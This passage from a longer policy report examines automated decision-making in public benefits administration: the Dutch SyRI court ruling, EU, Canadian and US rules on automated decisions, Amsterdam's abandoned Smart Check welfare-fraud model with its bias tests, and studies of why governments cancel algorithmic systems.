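| Wages reported by her employer | Change them only with the employer's help |
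| Her age or nationality | Nothing |
| Missing receipts | Keep her receipts, as the agency wants |

Secrecy is most useful for the first of these, although fraudsters may work out such an easy trick anyway. Keeping the use of age or nationality secret does little to prevent fraud and can hide discrimination, as the nationality variable in the Dutch childcare benefits model illustrates. Being open about the role of receipts helps the agency.

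The Danish farm agency used openness in this way. Its phone app marks each field green, yellow or red, depending on whether the field appears to meet the subsidy conditions, and farmers can send in more evidence before the agency decides. If a farmer does just enough to turn a field green, the subsidy still achieves its purpose as long as that means growing the promised crop.

An agency can also publish which data a model uses, withhold the exact score that triggers an investigation, and let a court or regulator inspect the rest in confidence. The Dutch government lost the SyRI case partly because there are options like this between full publication and complete secrecy.

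### The SyRI ruling

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, combined Dutch government records to find people who might be committing benefit, tax or employment fraud. It worked in four steps:

1. Two or more public bodies, such as a municipality and the tax authority, asked the social affairs minister to run a project, typically in a poor neighbourhood.
2. They supplied personal data. The law allowed 17 broad categories, including work, taxes, property, benefits, debts, education and health insurance.
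3. A separate organisation replaced names with codes, combined the files and compared them with a risk model.
4. The ministry's inspectorate analysed the flagged cases further and sent risk reports to the participating bodies, which could then investigate.

The government did not automatically tell people that it had analysed their data or issued a risk report about them. A report alone did not stop anyone's benefit.

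Several civil-rights groups and the trade union federation FNV took the state to court. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, supported them with a written submission. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

The court accepted that fighting fraud was an important aim and that the government could use new technology for it. But it found that the law did not strike a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion into people's lives, mainly because outsiders could not check the system. The state refused to disclose the risk model and its indicators, partly because people might adapt their behaviour. It described the model as a simple decision tree, but the court could not verify this. People named in a risk report could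 not defend themselves against it effectively.

Secrecy also made it impossible to rule out discrimination. SyRI had been used only in so-called problem neighbourhoods, and the court saw a risk that it would link poverty or a migrant background with fraud, but did not find that it had done so. The court also left open whether a risk report was an automated decision under EU data protection law. It did not rule on the model's accuracy, although the newspaper *de Volkskrant* had reported in 2019 that SyRI had not yet uncovered any fraud.

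The court declared the SyRI provisions non-binding, which ended the system, and the government did not appeal. The ruling does not prohibit combining records or using risk models. A system might have survived if it had used less data, given better notice to the people affected, and been open to inspection by an independent body.

### Europe's rules on automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that significantly affect people and are made by software alone. It allows them if a contract requires them, if the person explicitly consents, or if legislation authorises them and provides safeguards. Agencies mostly need such legislation. Germany, for example, has allowed fully automated administrative decisions since 2017 if a specific law permits them and the decision involves no discretion.

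Such a law both restricts and encourages automation. It stops an agency from automating a hardship application, but makes clear that automating a fixed entitlement is safe. Jonk and Iren interviewed officials at eight Dutch municipal organisations and found them cautious about algorithms and eager for national guidance and even supervision. Clear rules might lead such agencies to adopt more tools.

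Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made Article 22 harder to avoid. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. By the same reasoning, an agency can't necessarily escape Article 22 by having a caseworker approve whatever a risk score suggests.

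In the second case, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of how her data had been used. It said a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the credit company claimed a trade secret, it had to show the information to a court or regulator, which would decide how much she could see.

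The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus package. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) objects that this would move away from the current general ban on fully automated decisions. The EU's data protection authorities want the change clarified, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*. Member states also seem to have had doubts, since EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text dropped the change to Article 22's structure. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but they still have to negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

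The EU's AI Act adds duties for public bodies that use high-risk systems, including AI that helps decide who gets or keeps essential benefits. Before first using such a system, they must assess its effects on fundamental rights. They must also tell the people affected that they are using it and assign trained people to oversee it. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the Act doesn't cover software that only applies rules written by people, even if it decides many claims.

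These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published an amendment that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems like these. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) confirms that the delay covers organisations that use the systems as well as those that supply them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow creation of national authorities. The Act's right to an explanation is in a different chapter, but it applies only to systems classified as high-risk, and *Article 113* shows that the classification rules were also postponed. Claimants may therefore get little use from this right before the end of 2027.

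The amendment also lets agencies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias in a wider range of AI systems. Without such data, an agency may not notice that its model treats a group unfairly.

### Canada and the United States

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, applies to federal systems that make administrative decisions or help officials make them. A department must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The score places the system on one of four levels, and higher levels require stronger safeguards. The software may decide alone at Levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

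Suppose a hypothetical benefits system scores 55% for risk, which puts it on Level III. If its safeguards earn at least 80% of the available points, the department can reduce the risk score by 15%. That moves the system to Level II, where a human no longer has to make the decision. This rewards departments for adding safeguards, but also for describing them generously, since they fill in the questionnaire themselves.

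In the United States, OMB's memo M-25-21 of April 2025 directs federal agencies to remove barriers to AI and adopt it faster. But it also requires them to test high-impact uses before deployment, assess their effects, monitor them, train the staff who operate them, and give people access to human review and appeal where appropriate. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply, and had to stop any noncompliant high-impact use unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver.

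The two aims are compatible if the safeguards prevent expensive failures. But the agency decides whether a use is high-impact, and an agency under pressure to adopt quickly has a reason to decide that it isn't. A memo is also easier to replace than a statute, and M-25-21 replaced M-24-10 after about a year.

### Whether accuracy is enough

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that even an accurate system can lack legitimacy, which exists when the people subject to a system widely believe that it exercises power rightfully. Abiri draws on the psychologist Tom Tyler's finding that people are more willing to accept unfavourable decisions if the authorities explain themselves and treat them with respect. Abiri concludes that a recognised public body should make the rules, that people should be able to understand them, and that anyone affected should get an impartial review.

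Where individual explanations are not feasible, Abiri would accept substitutes such as published principles for the whole system. Such principles would help a journalist or a member of parliament more than someone refused housing benefit, who needs to know which figure put them over the limit.

Defining legitimacy by what people believe also has a problem. A polite, well-written letter may persuade someone to accept a wrong decision, and many people paid Robodebt's demands. Courts therefore have to ask whether a decision was lawful as well as whether people accepted it.

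Defenders of automation reply that human decisions often lack legitimacy too. Many of Roehl's interviewees were "paper-pessimists", Roehl's term for people who thought traditional casework was prone to error. Some also found its written reasons hard to understand, even when those reasons met the legal requirements. The Danish homeowners whose neighbours received very different valuations had little reason to trust the old method. And a family that waits eight months for a carefully reasoned decision on a benefit may lose its home in the meantime.

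This is a good argument for applying the same four requirements to officials and software, but a poor justification for using software that fails them. The Danish property system suggests that an agency can both automate a decision and explain it better than before if it designs the explanation along with the model.

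## How agencies handle conflicting goals, and when they drop a tool

The Danish agency that passed over a more accurate property model because it could not explain the results made a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. Thacher and Rein (2004) argue in *Managing value conflict in public policy* that governments' other ways of dealing with such conflicts can also be rational. Calculating a trade-off requires a common scale, and officials may have no way to say how many euros of recovered benefit would justify one false accusation.

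Thacher and Rein describe three alternatives: assigning each value to a separate unit, focusing on each value in turn, and deciding case by case. Stewart (2006), in *Value Conflict and Policy Change*, added three more: favoring one value over the others, blending values, and shifting the emphasis in small steps. De Graaf (2025), in *Value-Based Governance*, reviewed the research on the drawbacks of each.

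### Five ways to run one risk score

A housing benefit agency might use a risk score to choose which claims to investigate. It would want to recover overpayments, but also to pay people promptly and leave honest claimants alone.

The agency could give each goal to a separate unit. An enforcement team runs the score and has a target for money recovered, while a payments team has a target for waiting times. De Graaf points out that this gives every goal a committed defender. But if the payments team notices that the score keeps flagging people on weekly wages, it has no authority over the model, and the enforcement team, which does, never hears the complaints. Both teams can meet their targets while a claimant waits two months for her money, because her case counts as an investigation rather than a late payment.

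An agency could also pursue its goals in turn, investigating more people after a fraud scandal and fewer after a scandal about false accusations. Dutch benefits policy has swung this way. In the early 2010s a gang got Bulgarians to register at Dutch addresses and claim benefits, which the tax authority paid before checking the claims. The outcry led to a strict anti-fraud law, and the childcare benefits affair later caused an outcry over false accusations. An agency can learn from each swing, but people who claim in a strict year suffer for it. A model trained on investigations from the strict years may also continue to reflect those years' priorities after the policy has changed.

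Caseworkers can weigh both goals in every file by comparing each flagged claim with similar past ones, but this is slow. At 40 minutes a file, the 6,500 flags in the earlier invented fraud example would take over 4,300 hours. It also makes policy hard to see, because the policy is spread across thousands of separate decisions. For example, caseworkers may come to accept weekly wages as a good explanation for a discrepancy, but a claimant who doesn't know this can't rely on it.

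Prioritizing one goal over the others is the easiest approach to manage. If the monthly report contains only the money recovered, staff know what to do, but false accusations go unnoticed because nobody counts them. Stewart calls one version of this "technicization", or settling a conflict of values by technical means. For example, when an analyst sets the statistical threshold for investigation at 0.10, they also decide how many honest people the agency will investigate.

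De Graaf blames the childcare benefits affair and Robodebt on governments that put fraud control and savings above fairness and lawfulness. This explanation is plausible, but both cases are well known because they ended in scandal. Agencies that put one goal first without disaster attract fewer inquiries, so these two cases can't show how risky the approach usually is.

Finally, the agency could blend the goals by promising a score that is both effective and fair. De Graaf found that blending can produce inventive solutions but gives staff little day-to-day guidance. It can also hide poor performance, because managers who miss one goal can point to another. Amsterdam tried to blend the goals within the model.

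### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, caseworkers read welfare applications and send doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that more than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing a model, Smart Check, to take over this first screening. It wanted fewer investigations, a larger share of them finding errors, and no bias against vulnerable groups. It forecast savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection. The city disclosed several versions of the model to the journalists who wrote the article.

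The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 inputs such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits. It left out gender, nationality, age and postcode, and chose a type of model that lets staff see how each input affected a score.

In autumn 2021 the city presented the plan to its Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and advocates. The team dropped some inputs, including age, in response to the council's comments. But the council mainly objected to the project itself, and in March 2022 it wrote that the city should stop, because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and scoring everyone was therefore disproportionate. The project's manager thought the members were too emotional about the benefits system ever to agree. The members' view may be common among people on benefits, however. Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?*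 reports research in which a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI and did not change their basic rejection of it.

The city's data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, and it continued.

### Testing and correcting the model

The first tests, in May 2022, went badly. The table uses figures from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* to show how the first model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures.

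| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Applicants with nothing to investigate whom the model flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city chose to equalise the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of groundless investigations evenly. By the measure in the fourth row, the model was harder on Dutch applicants. The city had to choose a measure because Chouldechova's formula implies that a model can't equalise all the error rates when the groups differ.

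The team also tested the caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western nationalities, and men more often than women. The caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

To correct the model, the team reweighted its training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others. Suppose investigators had found problems in 30 of 40 non-Western applicants and 30 of 60 Western ones, or 60% overall. (These figures are invented.) One common method gives these weights:

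| | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, problem found | 30 | 0.8 | 24 |
| Non-Western, no problem | 10 | 1.6 | 16 |
| Western, problem found | 30 | 1.2 | 36 |
| Western, no problem | 30 | 0.8 | 24 |

The weighted data show problems in 60% of each group, so the model is less likely to associate problems with non-Western applicants. Amsterdam moved its weights in the same directions. The weighting makes sense if the original difference came from investigators' prejudice, but if the difference was real, the model learns something false.

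At first the correction seemed to work. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly as a group and still discriminate against migrant women.

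### The pilot and the decision to stop

In 2023 the city used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The pilot ran from April to July according to Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's description of the tool, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model flagged more applicants than caseworkers would have and was no better at finding the ones worth investigating. Its bias had also reversed, so that it was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

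Accounts differ on how the city compared the model with its caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing each application at the same time as the model. Lighthouse Reports says that the model completely replaced the old screening, which made a direct comparison impossible. The city's description fits the second account better, because in it staff check applications only after the model has labelled them. If the second account is right, the city was comparing the pilot with earlier results, and a change in who applied could explain part of the difference.

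The team probably got the extra flags because it set the threshold too low. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Raising the threshold would have reduced the flags.

The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. Suppose, using invented counts, that the pilot had scored 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 90 of the men and 110 of the women. The women's count is 22% higher, but a model that treated both groups equally would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

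Project staff wanted another 12 months to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, stopped the pilot at the end of November 2023. He later explained that a model with so much bias would have been very difficult to justify. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Amsterdam's model was unfair despite its careful design, but that care let the city discover the problem before relying on the tool for years. Rotterdam, by contrast, never tested whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, according to Lighthouse Reports. Amsterdam's experience also suggests that a bias correction may work on old cases but fail on new ones, so agencies need to repeat their tests after launch.

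One short pilot doesn't show that every such model would fail, that Smart Check would have failed with a better threshold, or that caseworkers are fairer. Amsterdam went back to a process that it had found to be biased in its own tests, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. The Participation Council's objection applies even to an unbiased model, which would still have scored every applicant to find a small number of frauds. De Zwart suggested searching instead for people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply.

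Other cities could learn from the pilot's results, but in September 2025, two years after the pilot, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register did not include them. The city had marked Smart Check as out of use there but still claimed that it judged applications better than staff and treated most groups more equally.

### Sixty-one cancelled systems

Researchers have to search for abandoned tools because few governments publish a list. In the Data Justice Lab study *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) found 61 automated systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They asked experts for examples and searched news reports and official documents, mostly in 2020.

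In 31 of the 61 cases, agencies cancelled a system they had put into use. They cancelled another nine systems after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums that apparently came before any use, many of them on facial recognition. Policing and law accounted for 32 of the 61 cases, and welfare and benefits for 12.

| Factor in the decision | Systems |
|---|---|
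| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Company withdrew the product | 3 |

The factors overlap, averaging about 2.4 per system. "Legal action" includes nine city council bans as well as lawsuits like the one that ended SyRI. Doubts about effectiveness are the most common factor, which gives some support to the idea that agencies drop tools that don't work, but outside pressure often accompanied these doubts. Of the 31 systems cancelled after use, 17 had faced critical or investigative media coverage, and government reviews or legal challenges ended 18.

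The method probably exaggerates the role of the media, because a search of news reports is more likely to find a public scandal than a tool that a manager quietly switched off. It also can't show what share of tools agencies abandon, since nobody knows how many they were using.

A later study, *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024), compared 24 abandoned algorithms with 16 that were still in use despite campaigns against them. The cases include companies' products as well as government tools. The campaigns tended to go through six phases, though not always in order: people discovered a harm, gathered evidence, publicised it and confronted the owner, who then decided what to do and, in the abandoned cases, shut the algorithm down.

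In Arkansas, for example, an algorithm cut the hours of home care that disabled people received through Medicaid, and no state official could explain why one recipient's hours were cut. The state dropped the algorithm three years later, after a court invalidated it. Whether agencies dropped a tool depended partly on how visible the tool and the criticism were, and on the regulations in force. This helps explain why a hidden risk score can outlast a public chatbot that makes equally bad mistakes. But Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues relied on public sources and chose cases where critics had alleged harm, so their study provides little evidence about tools that agencies drop because they are expensive or useless.

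### What "retired" means in the US inventory

The US federal inventory for 2025 marks 314 of its 3,611 AI uses (about 9%) as retired. OMB defines a retired use as one that was in the previous year's inventory and that the agency has since stopped developing or using. The definition covers a failed fraud model, an unfinished prototype and a chatbot replaced by a newer one.

If agencies followed the definition, all 314 retired uses came from the 2,133 in the 2024 inventory, so agencies gave up about 15% of their tools during the year. The 9% figure is lower because its total includes many new tools. The 15% is approximate, since some uses on the 2024 list may already have been retired.

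Individual tools are hard to trace because many entries lack a consistent identifier. Brookings could match only a little over 1,000 uses by name and agency between the two years. Agencies might have renamed the rest of the 2024 entries or dropped them without saying so. The record will also become shorter. The CIO Council's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) required agencies to keep retired uses on the list and mark them as no longer in use, but the 2025 rules require them to report a retired use in only one further inventory.

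### Why agencies keep tools that disappoint

Money already spent is a bad reason to continue, because the agency can't get it back either way. Amsterdam had already spent €535,000 and had to decide whether another 12 months of testing was worth the additional cost. But an official who stops a project has to explain the loss immediately, and extending the project can delay that explanation for a year.

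Contracts also make it harder to drop a tool. An agency that cancels early may owe the vendor for the rest of the term and may be unable to take its data with it. US government agencies often depend on contractors, which helped develop 72% of the deployed AI uses for which agencies reported who developed them, according to Brookings.

The agency also needs people who can do the work without the tool. Amsterdam could return to its caseworkers because it still employed them. The Dutch student grants department would have found this much harder after clerks replaced the officers who knew how to assess an application. Technical staff matter too, because they can tell whether a model is failing. Brookings warns that the 2025 cuts to the US federal workforce may have removed recently hired AI specialists, who were easier to dismiss than permanent staff.

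Politics can protect a failing policy even when officials know about the harm. In September 2014, during the childcare benefits affair, a member of the benefits management team circulated files on parents who had suffered "painful outcomes". Government lawyers replied that everything was legal. De Graaf also cites an account that a draft proposal to limit repayments never reached the minister, perhaps because officials thought the political timing was wrong.

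Often nobody can prove that a tool is disappointing because the agency didn't measure its performance before adopting it. Reporting rules don't guarantee better evidence. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about safeguards such as monitoring and pre-deployment testing.

### How to notice failure early

Before introducing a tool, an agency should record how many cases its staff flag, how many of those flags are right, how long decisions take and how many appeals succeed. It should then randomly assign new cases to the tool or the old process. Random assignment avoids the uncertainty in Amsterdam, where the model may have scored a different group of applicants from the one caseworkers had screened earlier.

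The trial also has to be large enough to detect an improvement. In an invented example, 45% of caseworkers' flags are right and the agency hopes for 55% with the tool. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual 5% significance level, the agency needs about 390 flagged cases in each group. If each process flags 7% of applications, the trial needs about 5,600 applications per group, or 11,000 altogether. Amsterdam's pilot had fewer than 1,600. A small city could run a longer trial or join with other cities.

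Successful appeals can alert an agency to problems, but their number is a poor measure on its own. In the earlier invented example of the housing benefit letters, successful appeals fell from 180 to 50 a year because claimants could no longer tell what to contest. The agency should also ask independent reviewers to check a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed.

A stopping rule sets out in advance which results will end the trial. Our imaginary housing benefit agency might adopt this one for a 12-month trial:

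| Result | Limit |
|---|---|
| Share of flags that are right | At least 5 percentage points above caseworkers |
| Number of people investigated | No more than under caseworkers |
| Wrongful refusals in the random sample | No more than under caseworkers |
| Wrong flags in any large group | No more than 20% above the average |

Each limit resembles what de Graaf calls a floor, a minimum level of attention to one value that the agency must keep while it pursues the others. The rule should specify what happens to flagged claimants if the tool stops, and who makes the decision. It should also set fixed dates for checking the results and allow for chance variation. If managers check every week and drop the tool at the first bad result, they will eventually abandon even a good one.

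Amsterdam came fairly close to this. It had announced that it would judge the model on bias and on how it performed compared with caseworkers, and the team knew that uncorrected bias would end the project. But after seeing the results, the staff and the responsible official still disagreed about whether to work on the model for another year or end the project immediately. A numerical limit might have settled the disagreement.

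Agencies can also get around a stopping rule by reclassifying a tool so that the rule no longer covers it. FedScoop reports that some US agencies removed the high-impact label from their tools around the April 2026 deadline for high-impact AI uses. The 2025 inventory lists 110 uses that were presumed high-impact under OMB's rules but that agencies decided were not. Some of these decisions may be correct, but an outside body, such as an audit office, would have less to gain from deciding that a use is not high-impact.
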